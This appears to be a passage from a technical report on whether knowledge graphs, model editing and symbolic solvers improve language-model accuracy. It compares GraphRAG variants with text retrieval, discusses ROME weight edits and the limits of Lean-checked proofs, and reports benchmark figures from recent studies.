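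A curated knowledge graph is one that people compiled in advance, often from trusted databases. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, 2026) used a medical graph with about 129,000 entities and 8.1 million relations. A language model picks out the names in the question. A program then finds them in the graph, follows links for up to two steps, and writes what it finds into the prompt as triples. This method suits questions such as "Which gene is involved in vesicle transport, is located in the kinetochore and takes part in the antigen processing pathway?" The answer is the gene linked to all three, even if no document mentions them together.

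Most organisations have documents but no such graph, so a language model has to build one:

1. The model reads each chunk and lists the entities in it and the relations between them.
2. A program merges entities that appear to be the same and standardises the names of relations.
3. When a question arrives, the program finds the matching entities and follows their links.
4. The program puts what it finds in the prompt.

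Systems differ mainly in the last step. Some supply only triples. Microsoft's GraphRAG, which gave its name to the whole approach, also groups closely linked entities into communities and has a model write a summary of each. Its "local" search fetches the entities in the question and their surroundings in the graph, while its "global" search fetches only the summaries. HippoRAG 2 uses the graph as an index to the original text. It scores the entities that match the question, spreads those scores along the links, and fetches the passages with the highest scores. The score can therefore spread from Kjaer Weis to its founder, and then to the page about the founder's childhood.

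### Comparing graphs with text

Almost any source of facts looks good next to a model with no source at all. Tuora, Galiński and colleagues (2026), in *UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG*, ran all but the curated graph on the same questions. These are some of their scores for the answers, where 1 is perfect:

| Questions about | Model alone | Text retrieval | Microsoft's GraphRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
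| Covid research | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Device manuals | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Technical support | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Linked facts (MuSiQue) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Microsoft's GraphRAG beats the model alone on three of the four sets, but text retrieval beats GraphRAG on all four. HippoRAG 2 scores slightly higher than text retrieval on two sets and slightly lower on the other two. The researchers work for Samsung and had a reason to want graphs to do badly, because they were promoting their own method, which builds an index of entities but no graph. However, their method also scored about the same as text retrieval.

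The benefit of retrieval is also limited. When the researchers gave the model the correct passages, its score rose only to 0.48 on the Covid questions and 0.53 on the manuals. Chen and colleagues similarly found with their medical data that retrieving more material brought more of the right entities into the prompt, but the answers did not improve in proportion.

In one well-known success for curated graphs, Juan Sequeda and colleagues at data.world asked GPT-4 business questions about an insurance database in 2023. It answered 16% correctly when it queried the database directly, and 54% when it queried a knowledge graph of the same data. The company sells knowledge-graph software. The study compared the graph with database tables, so it does not show that a curated graph beats text. But it suggests that organisations with well-structured data should give the model a description of what the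 data mean. Chen and colleagues also tested a much simpler way to use a curated graph, by writing each entity's direct links into its text description and then searching the descriptions as usual.

### One fact or several

Han and colleagues ran the most careful of the comparisons that separate types of question. They gave every method the same chunks and embedding model, and the same language model to write the answers. The table gives scores out of 100 with Llama 3.1 8B. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer for the first two sets of questions, and the percentage of correct answers for MultiHop-RAG.

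| In the prompt | Single facts (Natural Questions) | Linked facts (HotpotQA) | Linked facts (MultiHop-RAG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chunks | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

Text retrieval is more accurate on questions about single facts, while the better graph systems are more accurate on questions that require linking facts, by about two to three points on average. The gap is much larger on questions about the order of events, where text retrieval answered 31% correctly and local search answered 51%.

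Part of the graph's lead comes from a longer prompt. On MultiHop-RAG, local search supplied 9,770 tokens and text retrieval supplied 3,631. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B writing the answers, text retrieval's score rose from 65.8% to 71.0% when the researchers let it fetch more chunks, and the graph system scored 71.2%. On questions about the order of events, text retrieval rose from 26% to 44%, still behind the graph's 49%. The researchers say their main conclusions remain unchanged, which is true for questions about time, but the overall lead practically disappeared.

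Xiang and colleagues found larger gains. They compared seven graph systems with text retrieval on old novels and on medical guidelines. On single facts, the best graph system and text retrieval scored within two points of each other. On questions that required connecting several pieces of evidence, HippoRAG 2 scored 53 against 43 for text retrieval on the novels, and 62 against 59 on the guidelines. But picking the best of seven systems for each type of question favors the graphs, because nobody knows beforehand which system will win. Microsoft's GraphRAG, for example, scored highest on summaries of the novels and lowest on summaries of the guidelines. *RAGU* (2026), which tests another graph system on the same medical questions, also finds that the best system depends on the type of question.

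In practice, keyword search may be the strongest text-based alternative to a graph. *Aethel* (2026) tests linked questions about financial documents and measures how often a useful passage is among the first five results. Keyword search found one for 70% of the questions, the graph for 60% and embeddings for 45%. The graph did better on a question about how the investment firms Blackstone and Apollo each describe their "secondaries" business. Both text methods found passages about Blackstone but missed Apollo's, while the graph reached Apollo's through the shared topic. *HVM-GraphRAG* (2026) likewise finds that graph methods do not consistently beat keyword search on complex documents that mix text with other media.

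*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) tests a system for the staff of a scientific facility. Removing the graph lowered the score by 6.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 5.0. The graph may help a lot or not at all, and it would take a larger set of questions to tell.

A model without a graph can compensate by searching several times. To find where the founder of Kjaer Weis was born, for example, it can first search for the founder's name, then for that person's birthplace. Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* and still report a lead of about 27 points for graphs on linked questions. But the comparison is unfair to text, because the text program searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the graphs contained only the passages supplied with each question. The right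 page is much easier to find in a small set that is certain to include it.

Their comparisons within each method are more useful. Splitting a question into parts and searching for each one raised the text score on HotpotQA from 19 to 38 but lowered it on MuSiQue from 21 to 13. The graph's lead shrank from 14.7 points to 9.75 when a model with 7 billion parameters replaced one with 3 billion. Nearly all of these studies used small or older models to write the answers. If the trend continues, graphs will add less for today's leading models, which are far better at planning a search.

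### Summaries, and who judges them

Microsoft designed GraphRAG mainly for questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what its main themes are. Searching for chunks of text similar to the question works poorly here because no single chunk contains the answer. These questions also have no answer key, so developers ask another language model which of two answers is better and report the win rate.

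Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, tested this method by comparing the graph system LightRAG with itself. They generated two sets of answers to the same questions, so the result should have been close to a tie. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one set won 90% of the time. The judge preferred longer answers and whichever answer came first in the prompt. For answers of about 200 tokens, 25 extra tokens could make the win rates differ by more than 50 points. Even without these two biases, five runs of the same comparison between another graph system, FastGraphRAG, and text gave two wins for each side and a tie.

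The questions were also poor. Developers had a model write them from summaries of the documents. For a Harry Potter novel, it wrote one about how to predict box-office success from data, which nobody can answer from the novel, with or without a graph.

Zeng and colleagues wrote questions from specific passages, showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders, matched the answers' lengths, allowed ties and repeated everything 25 times. LightRAG, which had beaten text retrieval by 72% to 28% under the old method, now lost slightly. FastGraphRAG still beat text retrieval, usually by less than ten points. The graph systems did better relative to text retrieval on larger collections, which makes sense because these have more passages that look relevant but aren't.

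Han and colleagues found the same problem with summaries of meetings. When GPT-4o judged which summary was more comprehensive, local graph search won 97% of the comparisons with the summaries shown in one order and 12% with the order reversed. After averaging over both orders, they found that global search won 91% of the time on diversity and 29% on comprehensiveness. The newer GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to order, and its figures were 57% and 3%. Global search therefore produces summaries that cover more ground but leave out more detail. On the same data, it scored about half as high as text retrieval on overlap with human-written summaries, though those summaries answered fairly specific questions and so favoured detail.

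### What is missing from the graph

Triples scored low because many of the answers were missing from the graphs. Han and colleagues found only 65.8% of the correct answers as entities in their graphs for HotpotQA and 65.5% for Natural Questions, so no search of the triples could have succeeded for about a third of the questions. On HotpotQA, the prompt contained the answer 89% of the time with text chunks and 39% with triples.

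Missing facts do more damage when a question needs several of them. If each fact is in the graph with a probability of 0.8, and the gaps are independent, the chance of having all of them is:

```
one fact:     0.8              = 80%
two facts:    0.8 × 0.8        = 64%
three facts:  0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8  = 51%
```

If gaps in the graph were independent, it would need to contain each fact with a probability of about 0.965 to have a complete three-step chain 90% of the time. Gaps probably aren't independent, since a graph tends to contain a lot about famous subjects and little about obscure ones. Complete chains would therefore be more common than this calculation suggests for famous subjects and rarer for obscure ones.

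Text retrieval can also miss a passage at any step, but the passage is still in the collection, so a second search with different words may find it. No search will find a fact that the model left out when it built the graph. Combining sources helps because one may supply a fact that another lacks. If the graph holds 80% of the facts needed and the language model can supply half of the rest, each step succeeds with a probability of 0.9, and three steps all succeed 73% of the time.

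On MultiHop-RAG, 13.6% of the questions were answered correctly only by the graph system, and 11.6% only by text retrieval. A program that always chose the right method would have scored about 81%, compared with 67% for text retrieval and 69% for the graph system. Nobody has such a program, but putting the results of both searches in the prompt raised the best score by 6.4% with the larger model.

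When models extract facts from documents, they invent fewer than they miss. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a check of 6,014 model-extracted triples. It found something wrong with 2.4% of them, usually because the source did not state them directly, while 0.65% had no basis in the source. The check compared each triple only with its own source, so it would not have caught two sources that disagree, or one company under two names.

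*LinearRAG* (2025) and *MemGraphRAG* (2026) blame bad answers on errors made when a model extracts the graph from text. Both say these errors occur because the model reads each passage separately and never compares what it extracted with the rest of the graph. If one passage yields "Apollo" and another yields "Apollo Global Management" for the same company, a search that starts from the first name won't reach the facts stored under the second, which has the same effect as if those facts were missing.

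LinearRAG addresses this by leaving out the relations and linking entities only to the sentences and passages that mention them. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, LinearRAG came second among five graph methods on linked questions with one search program and last with another. HippoRAG 2, which extracts relations but fetches passages, came first with both. The best graphs in these tests served mainly to find text.

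The Atomspace would work badly if its contents were put in a prompt as bare statements. If developers stored the original sentence with each PLN evidence number, a program could use the Atoms to search and then give the language model the sentence to read.

A graph can also make a model less likely to say that there is no answer. On the MultiHop-RAG questions that the documents cannot answer, text retrieval responded correctly 96% of the time, local graph search 80% and global search 19%. A summary of a loosely related topic apparently makes the model more likely to try to answer.

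### What building the graph costs

Han and colleagues prepared the MultiHop-RAG documents for text retrieval in a little over two minutes. Building Microsoft's graph took about an hour and a half, and building the plain graph of triples took over two hours. On a set of long documents, HippoRAG 2 used 221 million tokens from start to finish, while text retrieval used 33 million. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a large comparison of retrieval methods, left GraphRAG out of its main experiment because extracting entities took about 14 hours per configuration.

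Fan and colleagues report the cost and time of building a graph from a million tokens of documents, using the inexpensive GPT-4o mini for extraction. Microsoft's graph cost $13.19 and took 1.72 hours, and HippoRAG 2's cost $2.85 and took 1.19 hours. At the same rates, Microsoft's method would cost about $13,000 for a billion tokens and take 72 days, unless the work ran in parallel. LinearRAG's graph had no model fees because the method does not use a language model to extract relations.

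Graph retrieval can also make prompts much longer. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, the average prompt for the novels had 879 tokens with text retrieval, 1,008 with HippoRAG 2 and 38,707 with Microsoft's local search. Some tokens are wasted because triples repeat both names for every relation between the same two things. Chen and colleagues wrote each pair once with all its relations, removed duplicates and had the model send several searches together, which cut token use by 19% to 53%.

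A stronger model can build a better graph. When GPT-4o built the graph instead of GPT-4o mini, the score on MultiHop-RAG rose from 71% to 75% with the larger Llama model writing the answers, but did not rise with the smaller one. The better graph also made both Llama models worse at recognising unanswerable questions. An organisation with a stable collection of documents and many linked questions might still find the graph worth building, but one whose documents change every week would have to keep rebuilding parts of it.

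### Changing a fact

If a company moves its head office from Lyon to Lille, an editor of a curated graph replaces one triple. A program asked for the head office's region then follows the link from Lille to Hauts-de-France and answers correctly, even though nobody edited the region. It can find the local time or the nearest airport in the same way, but it still has to withdraw any saved conclusions, such as the old region.

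Correcting a company's address in a graph built from documents can take several edits. If the old address was in Lyon, "Lyon" may also appear in the company's description, in the summary of its community (a group of closely linked entries) and in a duplicate entry under a longer name. With text retrieval, an editor can replace the page that gives the address, but old press releases will still contain the old one.

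The alternative is to change the model's weights. The best-known method is ROME, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022 and illustrated by moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. It treats one feed-forward layer as a key-value table. In a simplified form, W is the layer's matrix, k is the key vector for the company, and v is the value that would make the model answer "Lille". The method changes W just enough to return v:

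```
W_new = W + (v − W k) kᵀ / (kᵀ k)
```

In two dimensions, let W have the columns (2, 1) and (1, 1), and let the company's key be (1, 0). The table then returns (2, 1), which stands for Lyon. If (0, 3) stands for Lille, the formula replaces the first column with (0, 3), and the table now returns Lille for the company.

Another company in Lyon might have a similar key, (0.6, 0.8). Before the edit, the table returned (2, 1.4) for it, which is close to Lyon. Afterwards it returns (0.8, 2.6), which is closer to Lille, so the edit has changed the second company's location too. It would not have changed the result for a key at right angles to the first, such as (0, 1). Most keys in a real model are nearly at right angles, and ROME also adjusts the formula to protect common keys. The risk of unintended changes is greatest for similar subjects, such as two companies in the same business.

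Editing a fact in a language model teaches it one association and not its consequences. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested this with RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. If a model learns that a man has a new son, for example, it should also know that his daughter has a new brother. The editing methods did not change such related facts consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. In the same year Zexuan Zhong and colleagues built a similar test, MQuAKE, from linked questions. Edited models usually repeated the new fact when asked directly but failed badly when they had to use it as a step in answering another question. The researchers got better results by storing the edits outside the model and having it check each step of its answer against them.

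Repeated edits can also damage a model. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that models forgot facts gradually as edits accumulated, then suddenly lost much of their ability. Newer methods reduce this damage by steering each change away from what the model already stores. But Hochman and colleagues found that a single fact is spread over many layers, so a small edit is unlikely to reach everything that depends on it. A store's clearest advantage is that it makes facts easier to correct, though a plain list of changed facts in the prompt already provides much of that benefit.

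### When the store and the model disagree

A corrected store helps only if the model uses it. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet warn against treating "grounded" as "guaranteed". They count retrieval as neuro-symbolic only if explicit rules or operations constrain or check what the model does. By that standard, most of the systems in this section are not neuro-symbolic, because nothing constrains or checks what the model writes after the search.

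A language model sometimes ignores a document it has just read, and sometimes repeats the document's errors even when it knows the right answer. In 2021 Shayne Longpre and colleagues changed the names in passages and found that models often gave the original name from memory. In 2024 Kevin Wu and colleagues asked six leading models more than 1,200 questions, on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, and gave them documents in which the answer had been altered. When a model had known the right answer, it adopted the false one from the document more than 60% of the time.

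Here the models were right to resist, but a model can't tell a false document from a genuine correction by reading it. The models resisted more when the altered value was further from the truth and when they were more confident in their own answer. This is generally sensible, but it makes a model most likely to reject a correction that is surprising. If a regulator cut the maximum dose of a familiar drug to a tenth, the new figure would look like a typing error. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

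The order and mixture of evidence also matter. Jian Xie and colleagues found in 2023 that models readily accepted a coherent passage contradicting what they had learned in training if it was the only one in the prompt, but favoured what they had learned when the prompt contained passages on both sides. Leaving old press releases in the text collection after correcting the graph can therefore lead the model to repeat the old fact.

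Turning documents into triples does not show which documents are right. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes a test in which the program builds its graph from a mix of helpful and misleading documents, and notes that GraphRAG was not specifically designed to handle factual errors. A triple from a false document also lacks the context that might have made a reader doubt it.

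Developers don't have to rely on the model to get simple facts right. A program can copy the head office's address from the store into the answer, or reject any answer that doesn't contain "Lille". This works when the store has exactly one correct value and the program knows which one the question is about. It is much harder for a paragraph that combines ten facts, because each sentence can state its facts correctly and still connect them wrongly.

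## Does symbolic inference over stored facts reduce errors?

Symbolic inference almost eliminates errors in the reasoning steps, because a solver is a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules. But a language model usually has to translate the problem into formal statements first, and a mistranslation can lead to a wrong answer even when every step is valid. A false fact in the store has the same effect. In tests, solvers have helped a great deal with puzzles that have many interacting clues, but have done badly with ordinary statements of the sort OpenCog is meant to store.

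### From a puzzle to an answer

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, use a small puzzle to teach a model the method. Arnold, Peter and Eric live in houses 1 to 3. Each eats a different lunch (spaghetti, grilled cheese or pizza) and has a different favourite colour (yellow, white or red). The clues are:

1. The person who likes red and the person who likes yellow are neighbours.
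2. The spaghetti eater likes yellow.
3. The pizza eater lives next to the person who likes red.
4. Peter lives directly to the left of the spaghetti eater.
5. The spaghetti eater is Eric.

The model turns every name, lunch and colour into a variable whose value is a house number, and every clue into a line of code:

```
abs(red - yellow) == 1
spaghetti == yellow
abs(pizza - red) == 1
Peter == spaghetti - 1
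spaghetti == Eric
```

It adds that no two people, lunches or colours share a house. The solver then tries values and goes back whenever it reaches a contradiction. Eric can't be in house 1, because Peter lives to his left. If Eric is in house 2, red is in house 1 or 3, so the pizza has to be in house 2, where the spaghetti already is. Eric is therefore in house 3, which puts Peter in house 2 with grilled cheese and red, and Arnold in house 1 with pizza and white.

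This puzzle has only 216 possible arrangements, but one with six houses and six features has about 10¹⁷. A model reasoning in text tends to fail when it has to keep track of its guesses and retract them in the right order, which a solver does mechanically.

*Logic-LM* (2023) made this division of labour well known. A language model formulates the problem, a solver derives the answer, and a final step puts the answer back into words. The answer is certain to follow from the formulation, so it is right whenever the formulation is. LINC (2023) has the model write first-order logic and passes it to the theorem prover Prover9. In the tests in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025), the model makes several attempts, and a problem counts as wrong if Prover9 can't parse any of them.

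Logic-LM and LINC both brought gains, but unevenly. *SymbolLKG* (2026) lists scores for Logic-LM with GPT-4 on five sets of logic problems, which average 74.5%, compared with 69.6% for reasoning in text. Logic-LM scored 12 points higher than reasoning in text on ordering puzzles but 16 points lower on ProntoQA, a set of artificial syllogisms that GPT-4 already answered almost perfectly in text. LINC raised GPT-4's score by about 26 points on ProofWriter, another artificial set, but made little difference on FOLIO, whose problems people wrote in more natural English.

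### Puzzles gain, ordinary statements lose

He and Wang tested GPT-4o on more varied problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the best of the solver versions they tried on each set:

| Problems | Reasoning in text | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems with one input hidden | 90.3 | 87.8 |
| School word problems with large numbers | 69.1 | 78.0 |
| Logic puzzles like the one above, average | 28.2 | 71.7 |
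| Logic puzzles, hard ones only | 8.9 | 62.1 |
| Conclusions from everyday science facts (EntailmentBank) | 81.8 | 27.4 |

The solver helps when the difficulty is in the search or the arithmetic, but hurts when it is in the language. EntailmentBank is the dataset most like the contents of an Atomspace, and one of its statements is that the air contains less carbon dioxide after plants have absorbed some of it. A person sees at once how to use this sentence, but to use it in Prolog, the model has to decide what the objects are, how to express an amount that changes, and which unstated rules connect this sentence to the next one. If it leaves out one of those rules, the proof fails.

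The drop from 81.8 to 27.4 is probably exaggerated, because for this set He and Wang used only Prolog and gave the model no worked example. On the logic puzzles, the model scored 28.9 in the same setting, about the same as with text. One example of sentence-by-sentence translation raised the Prolog score to 58.8 and the Python score from 38.1 to 71.7. Without the example, the model tended to write a program that worked through the puzzle step by step, so it still did part of the reasoning itself and skipped some of it.

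Accuracy also falls as puzzles get larger. In Python, GPT-4o solved every two-house puzzle with up to four features but only 12.5% of those with six houses and six features. Larger puzzles have more clues, and one mistranslated clue is enough to make the answer wrong. The Prolog versions dropped to zero on most of the larger puzzles. Translation errors would lower the score gradually, so the search probably did not finish. Solvers usually fail by running out of time or memory, which is fairly harmless because they produce no answer instead of a wrong one.

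Current models reason much better in text than GPT-4o and also write better code, so both columns would be higher today, though it isn't obvious which would rise more. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) finds that, in a few narrow classes of problem, such as putting things in order, a solver helps small models that run on a user's own machine. It makes no claim beyond problems whose constraints someone can state explicitly. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trains a model by reinforcement learning to consult a solver over several turns, and reports substantial gains on logic tasks both like and unlike those in training. This is promising because a model that can query the solver again may notice that an answer makes no sense.

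### How often the translation is wrong

Syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, used to be the most common kind. They are easy to catch because the solver rejects the input, and the model can try again with the error message in its prompt. *LOGICPO* (2025) classifies 126 errors that Logic-LM made on FOLIO with GPT-3.5, of which 84 were syntax errors. Small open models did worse. According to *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* (2023), one model with 13 billion parameters produced parsable logic for 0.33% of ProofWriter problems, and a version trained to follow instructions did so for 71%. Better models have nearly solved this problem. In He and Wang's tests with large numbers, allowing GPT-4o up to ten retries raised its Python score only from 71% to 73%.

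The solver doesn't detect errors of meaning, so it returns a wrong answer without any warning. In examples from *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026), a model may write `like` in one premise and `likes` in the next, which a solver treats as two unrelated predicates. It may also drop the word "all" from a rule or add a premise that isn't in the text. Retrying doesn't help much with these errors. *LOGIC-LM++* (2024) reports that Logic-LM's formulations barely improved after several rounds of repair, since the solver found no errors to report.

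Measured rates of mistranslation vary with the material. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, changed the meaning. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examines 145 translations by seven systems that Lean had accepted as well formed but a review had rejected, and confirms 132 of them as mistranslations. Some were statements that are true whatever the subject, and others had conditions that nothing could satisfy. Mathematical sentences are unusually precise, so a rate below 19% for everyday English would be surprising unless the sentences were very simple.

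One way to detect errors of meaning without an answer key is to translate a rule into a formal version and back. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) tests this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The model formalises a rule, turns the result back into English and formalises that English again, and a solver checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Rules that failed the check had 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. The check is useful, but it can miss errors in the first formal version. If the rule is "Visitors under 12 must come with an adult" and the first formal version loses the age, the English version will be "Visitors must come with an adult", the second formal version will match the first, and the rule will pass. Someone still has to compare the final English sentence with the original.

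### Tests with OpenCog's kind of logic

These solvers use exact logic, whereas OpenCog's PLN uses strengths and confidences. The nearest experiment to OpenCog's approach uses Pei Wang's NARS, the system whose conclusions Goertzel compared with PLN's. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) introduces 1,000 English reasoning problems. A fixed program converts the first-order logic for each problem into Narsese, the language of NARS, and an engine called ONA answers "true", "false" or "uncertain". In one problem, Jasiah loves drawings and values creativity, and anyone who does both is artistic. The question is whether Jasiah is not innovative. Nothing connects being artistic with being innovative, so the right answer is "uncertain".

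The paper shows that the pipeline can run, but it can't show how often it is right. Gabriel and Wang kept only the problems that ONA answered correctly, so ONA's accuracy on them is 100% by construction. They also trained a small model, Microsoft's Phi-2, on the problems, but it reads the English and picks an answer without using ONA. They call its behaviour "encouraging" but give no score.

Two details of the conversion would matter in a real system. The program turns a rule of the form "A implies B or C" into two rules, "A implies B" and "A implies C". For example, "Every guest ordered fish or chicken" would become a claim that every guest ordered both. Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that the result is stronger than the original rule. They also treat a claim as true if its frequency (the NARS counterpart of PLN's strength) is 0.5 or more. A claim with equal evidence for and against it has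 a frequency of exactly 0.5, so it would come out as true.

An earlier system, NARS-GPT, connects GPT-style models to NARS for conversation and long-term memory, much as OmegaClaw does with its two engines. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test for PLN. Gabriel and Wang specify the test the field needs, in which a system receives only the English text of each problem, must write a program that runs, and is compared with a language model that answers directly. OpenCog's developers could adopt this test by converting the same problems to PLN, though they would have to restore the problems that ONA got wrong.

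### Puzzles that check the translation

A different kind of evidence comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) presents AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by a few built-in notions such as movement and counting. A short program that reproduces all the pairs is more likely to be the real rule than a long one that lists exceptions.

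AlexNot solves 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, a neural solver that won the 2025 competition, the combination scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, the site that hosts the competition. NVARC alone scored 27.64% on the public leaderboard in 2025, according to NVIDIA, whose researchers built it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives it 24.03%, but on a separate private set. The public figure is the fair comparison, so AlexNot, the symbolic solver, added about four points if the two years' puzzles are equally hard. This modest gain suggests that NVARC could already solve most of the puzzles AlexNot can.

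Neither score is competitive any longer. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private set in the 2026 results, and the best reached 91.25%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Its agents, based on an open language model, write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent inspects and revises the results. Case and Danger don't want a return to purely symbolic AI, and Frieder's result fits their view that networks and programs work well together. The approach works mostly because each puzzle comes with example pairs, so an agent can immediately tell when a program is wrong, whereas a statement like "Most swans in this park are white" comes with no examples to test it against.

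### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics is the best case for symbolic inference. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a proof in Lean of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and the theorem lists all the basic ones from which every finite group is built. The original proof ran to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines, far more than anyone could read in that time. Nobody had to trust the agents' reasoning, because Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, checked every step.

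The checking also exposed faults in the human proof, whose literature experts had relied on for decades. Most were typing errors or missing conditions, but Axiom listed 34 as noteworthy. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they reached the theorem by another route.

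A checked proof still establishes only its formal statement, which may differ from the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for whole numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's whole numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Such errors are harder to spot in larger theorems. The statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume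 so.

*The Faithfulness Gap* illustrates how different these errors can be with two faulty versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum. The first omits the condition that the set isn't empty. This makes it false, since a function on an empty set has no maximum, so nobody will be able to prove it and someone will notice the error. The second swaps the order of two phrases, so it claims only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it, but that proof wouldn't show that the function reaches a maximum.

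Xena considers Axiom's proof itself the strongest evidence that its statement is right. If a definition had left out one of the 26 exceptional groups, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and the agents could not have proved it. A definition that was too loose could still go unnoticed, but many mistakes are easier to catch in mathematics than in other subjects.

### A valid proof from a false fact

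Suppose a store contains one false fact and one true rule:

- Fact: marzipan is free of nuts.
- Rule: anything free of nuts is safe for Anna, who has a nut allergy.

Marzipan is made from almonds. The conclusion that it is safe for Anna nevertheless follows, and Lean accepts the proof:

```
theorem marzipan_is_safe (Food : Type) (marzipan : Food)
    (NutFree SafeForAnna : Food → Prop)
    (fact : NutFree marzipan)
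    (rule : ∀ x, NutFree x → SafeForAnna x) :
    SafeForAnna marzipan := rule marzipan fact
```

The last line validly applies the rule to marzipan, but Lean has no information about almonds. PLN would do no better, because a false premise with high confidence leads to a false conclusion with high confidence. A language model answering directly might well do better, because its training data includes many recipes. This is a drawback of moving the reasoning into a store, where a program can use only what somebody has entered. The advantage is that the proof lists both of its premises, so a person who doubts it has two lines to check.

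The more stored facts an argument uses, the more likely it is that at least one is false. In GPTKB 2.0, a store built from GPT-5.1's answers, people judged about 2% of the sampled triples false. If errors are independent, an argument that uses ten such triples has at least one false premise about 18% of the time, even if every inference step is valid. A false premise does not always lead to a false conclusion, but solvers make it easy to build arguments that use many facts.

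Checking premises is also harder outside mathematics because the terms have no agreed definitions. Mathematicians agree on what a prime number is, but "free of nuts" might or might not allow traces from a shared production line, or exclude peanuts, which are legumes. Two editors could enter contradictory facts and both be right by their own definitions. Belle and Marcus argue that logic alone fell short in early AI partly because it is hard to assert anything as categorically true, and they warn that neuro-symbolic methods are no magic solution for trustworthiness.

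A single contradiction in the stored facts lets a classical prover derive any statement, true or false. Suppose the store contains both "marzipan is free of nuts" and "marzipan is not free of nuts". The first statement implies "marzipan is free of nuts or Paris is in Peru". The second rules out the first half, so the prover can conclude that Paris is in Peru.

PLN and NARS avoid this because conflicting evidence only moves a strength towards the middle, and it affects only the statements about marzipan. For a large store of everyday facts from many sources, this is a better reason to choose OpenCog's logic than any accuracy figure published so far. But the user gets a number such as 0.5, and someone still has to decide whether Anna can eat the marzipan.
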